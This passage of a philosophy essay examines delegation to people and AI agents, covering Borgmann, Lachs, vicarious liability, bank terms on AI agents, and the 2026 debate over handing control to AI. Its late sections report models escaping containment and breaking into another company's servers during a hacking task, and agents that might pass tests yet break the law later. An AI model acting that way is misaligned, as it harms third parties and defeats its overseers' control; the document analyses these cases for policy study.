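The division of labour provides a less aristocratic argument for delegation. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men, each doing a few of the steps in making a pin, produced about 48,000 pins a day. He thought none of them could have made twenty alone. The people affected by a delegated task can benefit from specialists too. A professional manager knows how much notice the law requires and may have helped fifty tenants find somewhere else to live, while the owner has never done it. If the owner knows she loses her temper with the tenant, letting someone else talk to him may be considerate.

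Cases like this support De Mul's claim that outsourcing can enhance moral autonomy. On one common view, people are autonomous when they act on principles they accept on reflection, and anger or tiredness often stops them from doing so. Suppose the owner sets a program to hold back any letter she writes to the tenant after ten at night. The program restrains her only in the way she chose. It would do less for her autonomy if its makers had chosen the rules and she had never looked at them.

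The masters Aristotle wrote about had free time because slaves did their work. He defended slavery, but he also remarked that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would not need slaves. Machines can now weave by themselves, and if machines have no interests, someone who has software write her letters does not wrong it as a slaveholder wronged his slaves. She may still benefit from wrongs to other people, such as badly paid workers who mine the metals for the hardware or label the data. But a company could treat those workers properly and still sell her the software, whereas keeping someone as a slave is always mistreatment.

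In Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the bondsman works on things and comes to recognize himself in what he has made, while his lord only consumes it. The lord misses this recognition by not doing the work himself, and would still miss it if a machine replaced the bondsman. Several modern arguments against leaving the means to others develop a similar idea.

### Borgmann's device paradigm

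Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, compares a wood stove with central heating, which supplies only warmth. In Montana a century earlier, a family kept warm by felling trees, splitting and stacking the logs, and lighting a fire every morning. The father cut the wood, the mother built the fire, and the children kept the firebox full. The stove gave each of them a place in the household and gave the house a centre.

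Borgmann calls the stove a thing and the heating system a device. People cannot use a thing without dealing with the world around it, such as the woods, the weather and one another. A device consists of a commodity, which is what the device is for, and the machinery that produces it. The commodity becomes more "available" as it becomes more instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy to get. Engineers can replace the machinery completely without anyone minding, as when a quartz watch replaces a clockwork one. The better the machinery gets, the less its users notice it. In the end, people enjoy the commodity "as a mere end, unencumbered by means". Borgmann calls this pattern the device paradigm and thinks it has spread through modern life.

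A good letting service works much like a device. The owner asks for an empty flat and gets one without needing to know whether a man, a firm or a program emptied it. Not all delegation works this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* contrasts a drive-through burger with vegetables from a farmers' market. Other people do the work in both cases, but at the market the customer can meet the growers and see what the season has produced. Similarly, delegation is much less like using a device when a manager tells the owner about the tenant's new job and his worries over schools.

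Verbeek (2002), in *Devices of Engagement*, thinks Borgmann romanticizes the old tasks. Borgmann admits that people often found them burdensome, and the mother who got up in the cold to light the stove might have been glad of a thermostat. Verbeek's main objection is that Borgmann uses "engagement" for two different things. One is exertion, such as chopping wood to keep warm. The other is doing something meaningful for its own sake, such as playing the piano or cooking a meal for friends. Devices mostly save people exertion. They do not directly replace meaningful activities, since someone who runs for pleasure is not looking for a faster way to travel.

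Devices can also help people do things they find meaningful. Verbeek gives the example of students who often move and share housing, and can keep playing the piano only because electronic ones are light and work with headphones. Borgmann could accept much of this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, he distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as preparing a meal to share, and wanted people to cut back on devices rather than get rid of them. His remaining worry is that people who get used to having things done for them will stop taking up the good burdens. Whether they do depends on the person, and an owner who spends her free afternoons practising the piano has lost very little by not writing to her tenant.

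This part of Borgmann's argument shows at most that the owner may have a poorer life. But he also remarks that the lord and lady of a feudal household always had to reckon with their servants' moods, insubordination and frailty, and that devices remove this burden. This second point matters more to the tenant, because a manager who finds threats distasteful may refuse, resign or call the owner to complain. His reluctance is a nuisance to her, but she also learns something about the means from it. Software that does whatever it takes without complaint would spare her the nuisance, but she would not get the warning.

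### Acts that nobody feels are theirs

In *Intermediate Man* (1981), the philosopher John Lachs argues that much of modern life consists of what he calls mediated action, in which one person acts on behalf of another. The person who wants something done never experiences doing it, and this creates a psychic distance between him and the act. The person who does it thinks of it as someone else's, so there are acts that nobody feels are their own. When an owner has a manager remove a tenant, for example, the owner thinks about "vacant possession" and never sees the tenant's face, while the manager sees his face but thinks, "It's her flat and her decision."

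Unlike in a responsibility gap, the owner and the manager may both be fully to blame, but neither of them feels it. Lachs thought that knowing in the abstract that something is wrong is a poor substitute for experiencing it directly, and that decent people can therefore contribute to terrible things while each does something that seems harmless.

Technology can also change what people want. Waelbers argues in *Technological delegation* that technologies mediate our actions instead of just carrying them out, so our original aims change and the results are often not what we intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see through the order in which they present information. Suppose the owner opens a property app to check when the lease ends, sees how much the flat would fetch if it were empty, and by evening wants the tenant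 out. The app helped to suggest that end, though she may think she left only the means to the software.

Nobody could experience everything done on their behalf, and trying would be unbearable, but people can choose what to see up close. The owner need not watch the locksmith work, but she could meet the tenant once before deciding to evict him. Distance can also improve a decision. Surgeons usually avoid operating on their own children because strong feelings could affect their judgement, and an owner who has become fond of one tenant may treat the others unfairly.

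Lachs's argument can support a moral duty, because it concerns harm to other people. If distance makes the owner more willing to let the tenant suffer, she has a reason to reduce the distance, or to make up for it with rules such as "no visits after dark". Experiments on delegation can help measure how much difference distance makes. The duty would apply only where somebody might get hurt. The owner has no duty to feel closer to the person who cleans the windows, as long as the cleaner is safe and properly paid.

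### Moral skill and lack of practice

Shannon Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) starts from the idea that moral virtue requires skill as well as good intentions. A kind person has to notice that someone is upset, work out why, and find something to say that helps. People learn this by practising, making mistakes and seeing how others react. Sociologists had already described how machine tools could deprive skilled workers of their craft. Vallor thinks something similar could happen to moral skills if machines take over the situations in which people practise them, such as fighting wars and caring for the sick and elderly.

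Suppose an AI agent handles 200 messages from an owner's tenants over a year, answering 198 itself and passing on the two it finds hardest. One is from a man whose wife has just died and who cannot face packing. The owner must now handle the year's most delicate conversations with a hundredth of the practice she would have had from answering all the messages. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves operators to take over when something unusual happens, but takes away the everyday work that kept them good at it.

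Vallor's title mentions upskilling because technology could also improve people's moral skills. A program could point out that a letter sounds colder than the owner intended, and over time she might learn to notice this herself. Delegating well is also a skill. The owner who said "lawfully" but did not think of inspections at inconvenient hours could learn to give better instructions by imagining how each one might go wrong for the tenant. But this is easier for someone who has dealt with tenants. New skills may replace some of the old ones, but a principal who has never done the work will find it harder to judge whether someone else is doing it well.

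People can also learn patience without managing property, and an owner with three children and an elderly father probably gets plenty of practice. The deskilling argument is strongest when people delegate in many parts of their lives at once. If software also answers her father's messages and settles the children's quarrels, she will have few chances left to practise.

Losing a moral skill is bad for the person who loses it, but whether it wrongs anyone else depends on who relies on her. A doctor who leaves every diagnosis to a machine, and can no longer tell when it is wrong, fails her patients. A landlord who insists on speaking to bereaved tenants herself owes them some competence at it. If she lacks that competence, she should leave the conversation to someone who has stayed in practice.

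### Achievement and credit

People can deserve credit as well as blame for what a delegate does. Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), worry about the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap, in which something valuable happens and no human deserves much credit for it. On their account, how much someone has achieved depends on the value of the result, the person's causal contribution, how much they sacrificed through their commitment, and whether they acted voluntarily. If a machine does the difficult part of the work, the result can be at least as valuable, but the person contributes and sacrifices less.

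Suppose the owner wants to renovate the flat before she sells it. If she learns to plaster and spends her weekends doing it, the smooth walls are her achievement. If she pays a plasterer, they are the plasterer's. If a robot does the plastering, perhaps they are nobody's achievement, although the robot's designers may have achieved something by building it.

The best reply is that directing other people can itself be an achievement. A conductor makes no sound during a symphony and a film director may never touch a camera, but both deserve credit because they make many difficult decisions about how the work should go. We can credit Pope Julius II with choosing Michelangelo to paint the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, but not with painting it. People who use AI agents fall somewhere between the director and the pope. Someone who rejects forty versions of a design and can say what was wrong with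 each has done more than someone who accepts the first one.

A principal who leaves the means entirely open can therefore incur blame through a delegate more easily than she can earn credit. An owner can be to blame for a manager's threats because she was content for him to make them, which takes no effort or skill. If he had responded to the same instruction to do "whatever it takes" by finding the tenant a better flat, she would deserve almost no credit for his kindness.

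Losing an achievement is usually a personal loss, and it may be worth accepting. A chemist might feel cheated if software designs the cancer drug she spent her career looking for, but it would be very wrong to make patients wait so that she could find it herself. She would wrong somebody only if she claimed credit that belonged to a colleague. Studies of moral judgement can help show whether people generally value effort for its own sake or only admire it.

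### Acts that depend on who performs them

Some acts lose their point if the wrong person does them. Suppose the owner finds out about the threats and tells her AI agent to apologize to the tenant. It writes a graceful letter and sends it in her name, and she never reads it. The owner still has not apologized, because she has not admitted anything to the tenant or told him she is sorry.

The principal could still have had a lot of help with the letter. A friend could have suggested the words and a courier could have delivered them, as long as she read the letter and meant it. Some places let soldiers marry by proxy, and the marriage is just as binding when somebody else says the vows. In these cases, the admission or the commitment has to be the principal's own, but she need not perform every step. So it is more useful to ask which part of an act has to come from her than whether she may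 delegate the whole thing.

Care is more complicated because it has several ends. The owner's father is in hospital and needs someone to wash him. A nurse will do this better than the owner would, and he may prefer a nurse. He also wants his daughter to visit, and a nurse cannot do that for her. If she sends a companion robot, he may be less lonely, but she still hasn't visited him. She can leave the washing to the hospital with a clear conscience, but she still owes him the visit.

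Dorfman and Harel (2013), in *The Case Against Privatization*, argue that only the state can punish offenders. Punishing an offender involves condemning him as well as locking him up, and a private person or company has no standing to condemn him on behalf of everyone else. Prison officers can act in the state's name only if they defer to the state's view of what should happen, including when no rule covers the situation. Dorfman and Harel think this requires that political officials be able to intervene at any time. A private prison company follows its contract and uses its own judgement on anything the contract doesn't cover. On their view, what it does to prisoners is therefore not punishment by the state, even if it treats them better than a public prison would.

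A defender of private prisons could say that the court has already condemned the offender and the company only carries out the sentence. This is plausible for laundry and meals, but less so for solitary confinement, where whoever imposes it decides how harshly to treat the prisoner. But officers in public prisons also make such decisions, often with no minister watching. Dorfman and Harel can reply that the minister could step in, though a well-written contract might give her the same power over a company. They have a good argument for leaving certain decisions to public officials, but it is not clear that everyone who works in a prison must be a public employee.

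These examples, unlike the argument about achievement, usually involve moral duties. The tenant has a claim to an apology from the person who wronged him, and if Dorfman and Harel are right, prisoners and citizens can complain when the state leaves punishment to somebody else. These moral claims need not match the duties that courts treat as non-delegable. It can also matter who does something when nobody else has a claim. If the owner pays someone to go running for her, she won't get fitter, but she hasn't wronged anybody.

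### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger act of delegation, handing control of governments and companies to AI. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that AI would increasingly take this control. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people shared this view because they thought it inevitable, not because they thought it good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee at a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He did not want this but preferred it to everybody dying.

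The dispute sharpened on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people inside Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they said, people should drive much less, if at all. By the same reasoning, if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

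Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called AI governing society "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of AI completing tasks. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that giving AI more freedom in such work is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives. But he thought society might need to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI could build more powerful AI on its own.

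The distinction explains why the argument from self-driving cars does not extend easily to government. Passengers mostly want to arrive alive and care little who steers, while citizens want good laws and, in many cases, a say in making them. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Someone who judges government only by its results would have to disagree if an AI governed better. For Amodei, as for Dorfman and Harel, it matters who decides as well as what they decide.

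Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two executives seem to agree about government. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, sided with him. Others doubted Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer from his writing that he supported a handover.

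Some of those remarks fit his distinction better than others. In February, Amodei had said that "in life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, which could just mean letting it drive. In a 2024 essay, however, he described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

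Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that if AI is as transformative as Amodei believes, a democratic process should begin by deciding whether to build it, and no one has held a vote on that. This is a fair challenge to any company that says the public should be in control. In ordinary delegation, the principal chooses to hand something over, so voters who never agree to let AI take over a decision have not delegated it, even if they later get some influence over how the AI behaves.

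It would be hard to keep tasks and government apart even if everyone agreed to do so. Suppose a council uses software to rank applicants for its flats by need. This seems like a task, but it requires a judgement about whether a disabled man in a damp room needs a flat more than a family of five in a hostel. If the councillors settle that question in public and can change their answer, they are still governing, with the software as an aid, but if they never discuss it, they have left housing policy to the software.

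The councillors also have to understand what they are supervising. In Castro's article, the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, although nobody will have formally handed these fields over. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Amodei said people might want to do some things themselves even where AI does them better, partly to keep understanding important matters. The councillors might, for example, rank a few dozen applicants by hand each year and compare the results with the software's list. They would probably be slower than the software and make more mistakes, but they would be more likely to notice if it started to favour the wrong people.

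## How the law treats those who act through others

The Latin legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se* means that whoever acts through another does the act himself. Taken literally, it would make the owner of the flat answerable for the threats in all three versions of the case, as if she had shouted through the letterbox herself. English and American courts apply it more narrowly and largely agree on its limits, though the details vary by jurisdiction.

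### Authority

The maxim works best for contracts. Suppose the owner tells her manager that he may offer the tenant up to £2,000 to leave early, and the tenant accepts £2,000. She owes the tenant the money although she never spoke to him, because her instruction gave the manager actual authority to make the deal.

Now suppose she had privately set the limit at £1,000 but told the tenant, "He handles everything for me." She will probably still have to pay £2,000, because she led the tenant to believe, reasonably, that the manager could make such a deal. Lawyers call this apparent authority. She may also have to pay if she learns of an unauthorized deal afterwards and decides to keep the benefit, which is known as ratification. Some acts, such as giving evidence in court, are too personal to delegate.

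In the case of the £1,000 limit, the owner has done nothing wrong, except perhaps speak imprecisely. She has to pay because somebody must bear the cost of the misunderstanding, and the tenant had no way of knowing about the limit.

### Employees and independent contractors

Threatening a tenant is a civil wrong, and anyone who orders such a wrong is liable for it along with the person who commits it. If the manager is the owner's employee, the owner may be liable even if she didn't order the threat and was not at fault, because employers are vicariously liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of the job. Hart and Honoré's principle about free choices, which concerned criminal responsibility, doesn't help her here.

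Telling her manager to keep to the law does not protect the owner either. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival and overturned the other bus. His employer had told its drivers not to race or obstruct other buses, but it had to pay because he was still doing its business, however badly. An employer is not liable if the employee was pursuing his own ends. When an employee of the supermarket chain Morrisons leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues to take revenge on the company, the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable. Likewise, the owner would not normally have to pay if her manager threatened the tenant over a gambling debt.

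Most small landlords, however, pay a letting agent who runs his own business rather than employing a manager. People are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors. In another 2020 case, 126 people said that a doctor had sexually assaulted them during medical examinations that Barclays Bank required of job applicants and staff. The Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable because the doctor was in business on his own account. A landlord can still be liable for her own carelessness if she hires a contractor she knows to be a bully.

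| What the owner did | Must she pay if the manager is an employee? | Must she pay if he is a contractor? | Has she committed a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered threats | Yes | Yes, because she authorized them | Yes, as an accomplice |
| Said "whatever it takes" | Yes | If her words authorized threats, or she was careless in choosing him | If she intended to encourage threats |
| Asked for lawful means and never checked | Yes | Usually not, unless a special duty or statute applies | Usually not |

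All three owners have the same result in the employee column, though they deserve very different amounts of blame. The owner who asked for lawful means has to pay if her manager is an employee but usually not if he is an independent contractor, even if she took the same care in both cases. It is hard to see how his employment status could make that much difference to what she deserves.

### Duties that stay with the principal

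Courts sometimes make an exception to the contractor rule by holding that a duty is non-delegable. Despite the name, the principal may have someone else do the work, but she remains liable if that person does it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council's duty to her was non-delegable because the school had charge of her, she could not protect herself, and she had no say in who taught her.

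Landlords have some duties of this kind, and in England a statute covers a case very close to the flat example. Under the Housing Act 1988, a landlord can owe damages if "any person acting on behalf of the landlord" harasses a tenant into leaving. The court measures these damages by how much the landlord's interest rises in value when the tenant leaves. If the flat would sell for £300,000 empty and £270,000 occupied, the owner could owe the tenant £30,000. In *Sampson v Wilson* (1996), the Court of Appeal held that only the landlord owes these statutory damages, not the agent who did the harassing.

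The rule makes more sense as a way to stop landlords profiting from harassment than as a judgment about blame, since the landlord cannot keep the money she made from the empty flat. It would be very odd to conclude that she is to blame and the man who hammered on the door is not.

### Crimes committed through other people

Criminal courts distinguish much more sharply between the three owners. The owner who ordered threats is an accomplice, guilty of the same offence as the manager. To convict the owner who said "whatever it takes", a prosecutor would have to show that she meant to encourage a crime. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing another person's crime is evidence of intending to assist or encourage it, but is not the same thing. A court might treat the owner who hung up to avoid hearing about threats as wilfully blind, depending on the jurisdiction and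 the offence.

A different rule, innocent agency, applies when the person who carries out the crime does not know what he is doing. In *R v Michael* (1840), a woman who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and a five-year-old child gave some to the baby, who died. The court treated the mother as the killer, although neither the nurse nor the child had agreed to help her and the poison had reached the baby in a way she had not planned.

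The locksmith who changed the lock on the flat is in a similar position to the nurse. If the owner lied to him that the tenant had moved out, she has evicted the tenant through him. The maxim is close to literally true here, because the locksmith did not decide to evict anybody.

### Why employers pay without being at fault

Judges and legal writers give several reasons for vicarious liability. Employers have some control over how their employees work. They also benefit from the work, so it seems fair for them to pay for the harm it causes. They can usually afford to pay, or can insure themselves and spread the cost among their customers. The prospect of paying also gives them a reason to be careful.

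Suppose a property company has 100 managers, five of whom threaten a tenant each year, and each threat does £4,000 of harm. The company could prevent four of the five threats by spending £12,000 a year on supervision, which would be worthwhile because it would avoid £16,000 of harm. But if only the managers were liable, and they had no money, the company would save £12,000 by not supervising them. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would lose £20,000 a year without supervision and £16,000 with it, including the cost of supervision. A rule that made the company pay only when it was careless could have the same effect, but each tenant would then have to prove how much supervision was reasonable.

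Neither this arithmetic nor the company's benefit and ability to pay shows that it deserves blame for the fifth threat, which even good supervision would not have stopped. Control comes closest to showing this, because someone who could have prevented a wrong is often to blame for not doing so. But an employer is liable even when no reasonable precaution would have worked.

Courts hold employers vicariously liable without treating them as the wrongdoer. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver carelessly reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company was vicariously liable, and its insurers paid the father. They then sued the son in the company's name, and the House of Lords held that he had to pay the money back. Employers rarely sue their employees like this, but the decision fits the view that vicarious liability is a guarantee that the victim will be paid.

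Legal rules are better evidence about blame when courts are deciding whether to punish. Many American courts, for example, will not make a principal pay punitive damages for a delegate's wrong merely because she employed him. They ask whether she authorized the wrong, ratified it, or was reckless in choosing him, though some also consider whether he was a manager. Apart from the delegate's being a manager, these are the same factors that seemed to make a moral difference among the three owners.

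### From chatbots to AI agents

Lawyers generally regard software as a tool rather than a delegate. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential American summary of agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, an owner whose program sends a letter has sent it herself, much as if she had used a typewriter.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called that argument remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not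 taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only answered questions.

However, companies that supply software can be delegates. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man rejected for more than a hundred jobs sued the company whose software screened the applications. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let his age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants too. These preliminary rulings did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

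California has also passed a statute, Assembly Bill 316, that roughly matches the conclusion of the philosophical arguments about machines. Since it took effect in January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

Few governments have written rules specifically for AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal framework, which Singapore released in January 2026. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is more general. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims of a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a tenant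 tricked into moving by a forged letter could not use it to recover his moving costs.

### What the banks' terms say about AI agents

Contracts have changed faster than statutes. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, November 2026) reported that three American banks, Citi, PNC and Citizens, now hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts.

Citi's own terms support this. A new section of the user agreement that Citi (2026) updated that month warns customers against letting outside AI agents into their accounts. If a customer does so anyway, Citi will treat whatever the agent does as authorized. The customer is responsible even if the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its authority, except where the law provides otherwise. Citi also accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent was following instructions. If the agent leaks the customer's password, Citi will treat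 what other people do with it as authorized too.

Citizens Bank's position is less novel. A March 2026 version of its *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* already made customers responsible for payments by any third party to whom they gave their password, "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization". That rule would cover a nephew, and also a program if a program counts as a third party. Reports about PNC vary. The Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) also lists it among the banks that changed their terms, while The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) says that PNC restricted unauthorized transfers and payments by AI. A bank could do both, but blocking an agent is different from making the customer pay for its mistakes, and the claim about PNC's terms rests on press reports alone.

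Wells Fargo has made a similar change. Under its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat requests that come through an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, starting 24 November. Customers had already agreed, in the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), that they had authorized everything their human delegates did, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend". The banks are largely extending to software a rule they already applied to people.

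In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the rules under it, known as Regulation E, limit what consumers can lose through unauthorized transfers. Consumers cannot sign these rights away, even by agreeing to a bank's terms. But a transfer does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless she had told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The bank trade body CBA therefore argues that the limits may not protect customers who use agents.

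It is unclear whether this exception covers AI, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. Dickinson Bradshaw, a law firm, asks in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) whether a customer has authorized the purchase if her AI agent uses her debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. Citi's rule about leaked passwords looks even more doubtful, since the customer never gave the thief anything. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

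The usual reasons for vicarious liability support the banks only modestly. Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to return a tenant's $1,500 deposit and it sends $15,000 to a stranger. She chose the agent and benefits from using it, and a risk of this size might persuade her to approve payments herself. But she cannot inspect or repair the software, and she is probably the party least able to absorb the loss. The developer could correct the fault for every customer at once, and the bank could hold back a payment ten times larger than expected. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, thinks AI developers should also bear responsibility, according to The Korea Daily.

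Banks have other reasons to dislike these agents. In *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Albu (2026) reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. Bank of America said in October that it would limit agents' access while it worked out who was liable for their payments, and that a human should approve money leaving an account. That approval would have taken the owner a few seconds and saved $13,500.

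### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had begun an investigation in August, issuing a subpoena and accusing OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight".

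California's theory concerns what OpenAI itself did and failed to do, so it does not require a court to treat the software as an employee. The theory resembles ordinary negligence law, which makes people liable for foreseeable harm they should have taken more care to prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If reading an AI agent's letters costs the owner £15 of her time, and there is a 1% chance of a forgery that would cost the tenant £4,000, the expected harm is £40, so the owner ought to read them.

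OpenAI could say that nobody told the software to do what it did. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. That would be a weak defence on its own, because California's complaint is about the safeguards, and safeguards exist for when software does something it was not told to do. OpenAI would do better to argue that it could not reasonably have expected its containment to fail. Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the success of this argument may depend on how broadly they describe the harm.

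If California wins on this theory, the judgment will be better evidence of blame than an employer's vicarious liability, because it will rest on a finding of fault. But it won't be conclusive, because judges compare defendants with a reasonable person or company, and someone who sincerely did his best can fall short of that standard. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court held that acting honestly and to the best of his own judgement was not enough.

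### Building AI agents that refuse

All of these rules hold someone liable for a wrong after it has happened. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing wrongs by building AI agents that refuse to break the law. It concerns agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, and so could also commit many of the crimes and civil wrongs that people commit with computers.

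They mainly fear what they call AI henchmen, which O'Keefe describes in a Lawfare podcast as agents that are "perfectly loyal" to their principal and willing to break the law. A human manager might refuse to threaten the tenant out of decency or fear of prison, and he would be within his rights, since a delegate's legal duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. An AI henchman would have neither motive for refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues are especially worried about governments. An official who wants to persecute his opponents has usually needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. They argue in a Lawfare article that AI agents in high-stakes government work should have to refuse actions that violate a core set of prohibitions, including constitutional and criminal law.

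The proposal gives AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a partial precedent in Spanish law, which recognizes some entities that have no legal personality. Such duties could give engineers a standard to build to, but they would not give the tenant anyone new to sue. An agent with no property cannot pay him, so the owner or the developer would still have to.

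One objection is that the law is a poor guide to right and wrong. An agent that followed it perfectly could still make the tenant wretched or help enforce tyrannical laws. O'Keefe and colleagues can reply that they are proposing a minimum. Their agents would refuse to commit crimes, but would not be required to do everything that is legal.

Choosing which laws to include is harder. In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the proposal, a critic argued that few laws are always worth following, and that an AI that respected human preferences would follow those few anyway. The reply was that the AI need follow only a defined set of rules, not every law. The critic's second point also depends on whose preferences the AI respects. If it cared only about the owner's, it would have no reason to spare the tenant, but a rule against threats would protect him even if she wanted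 him threatened.

The law is also often unclear. A human letting agent who isn't sure whether a notice is valid can ask a solicitor. An AI agent that stopped at every doubt would be nearly useless, and one that resolved every doubt in its principal's favour would offer little protection. A sensible rule would have it refuse only clearly illegal acts and ask a human about the rest. That would stop it forging a letter from the council, but would leave many ordinary disputes between landlords and tenants unchanged.

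Hernandez Delgado also questions whether engineers can make AI agents follow the law reliably. An agent might refuse illegal requests during testing and comply with them later, and a principal who wants a henchman can look for an agent built without the restriction. The second problem is less serious for a government, which could require law-following agents in its own offices and let courts and auditors check them. A landlord who wants her tenant frightened could still hire a man to do it, but he would at least know that he could go to prison.

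## Experiments in which people delegate to other people

An owner might defend hiring a manager by saying that she is no harder on the tenant when she acts through him than she would be in person. Economists have tested versions of this claim with the dictator game. In its simplest form, a player called the dictator receives some money and decides how much to give to another player, the recipient, who cannot refuse or retaliate. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing, but many people give something when they make the decision themselves.

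### Sharing money through a delegate

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which some principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired delegates to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when delegates decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

Competition helps to explain this, because the delegates wanted principals to hire them. Suppose one delegate gives recipients $3 out of every $10, another gives $2 and a third gives $1. Principals who want more money will move to the third, and the other two will have to give less to keep their clients. Sharing then falls towards zero, although no principal has told a delegate to be selfish. Similarly, an owner who always rehires whichever letting agent gets tenants out fastest could end up employing a bully without asking for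 one.

Hamman and colleagues also suggest that people delegate to avoid taking direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. This would fit Lachs's idea that acts done through others can feel like nobody's. But competition could drive sharing down even if everybody felt fully responsible, so low sharing alone does not show that the principals felt less guilty.

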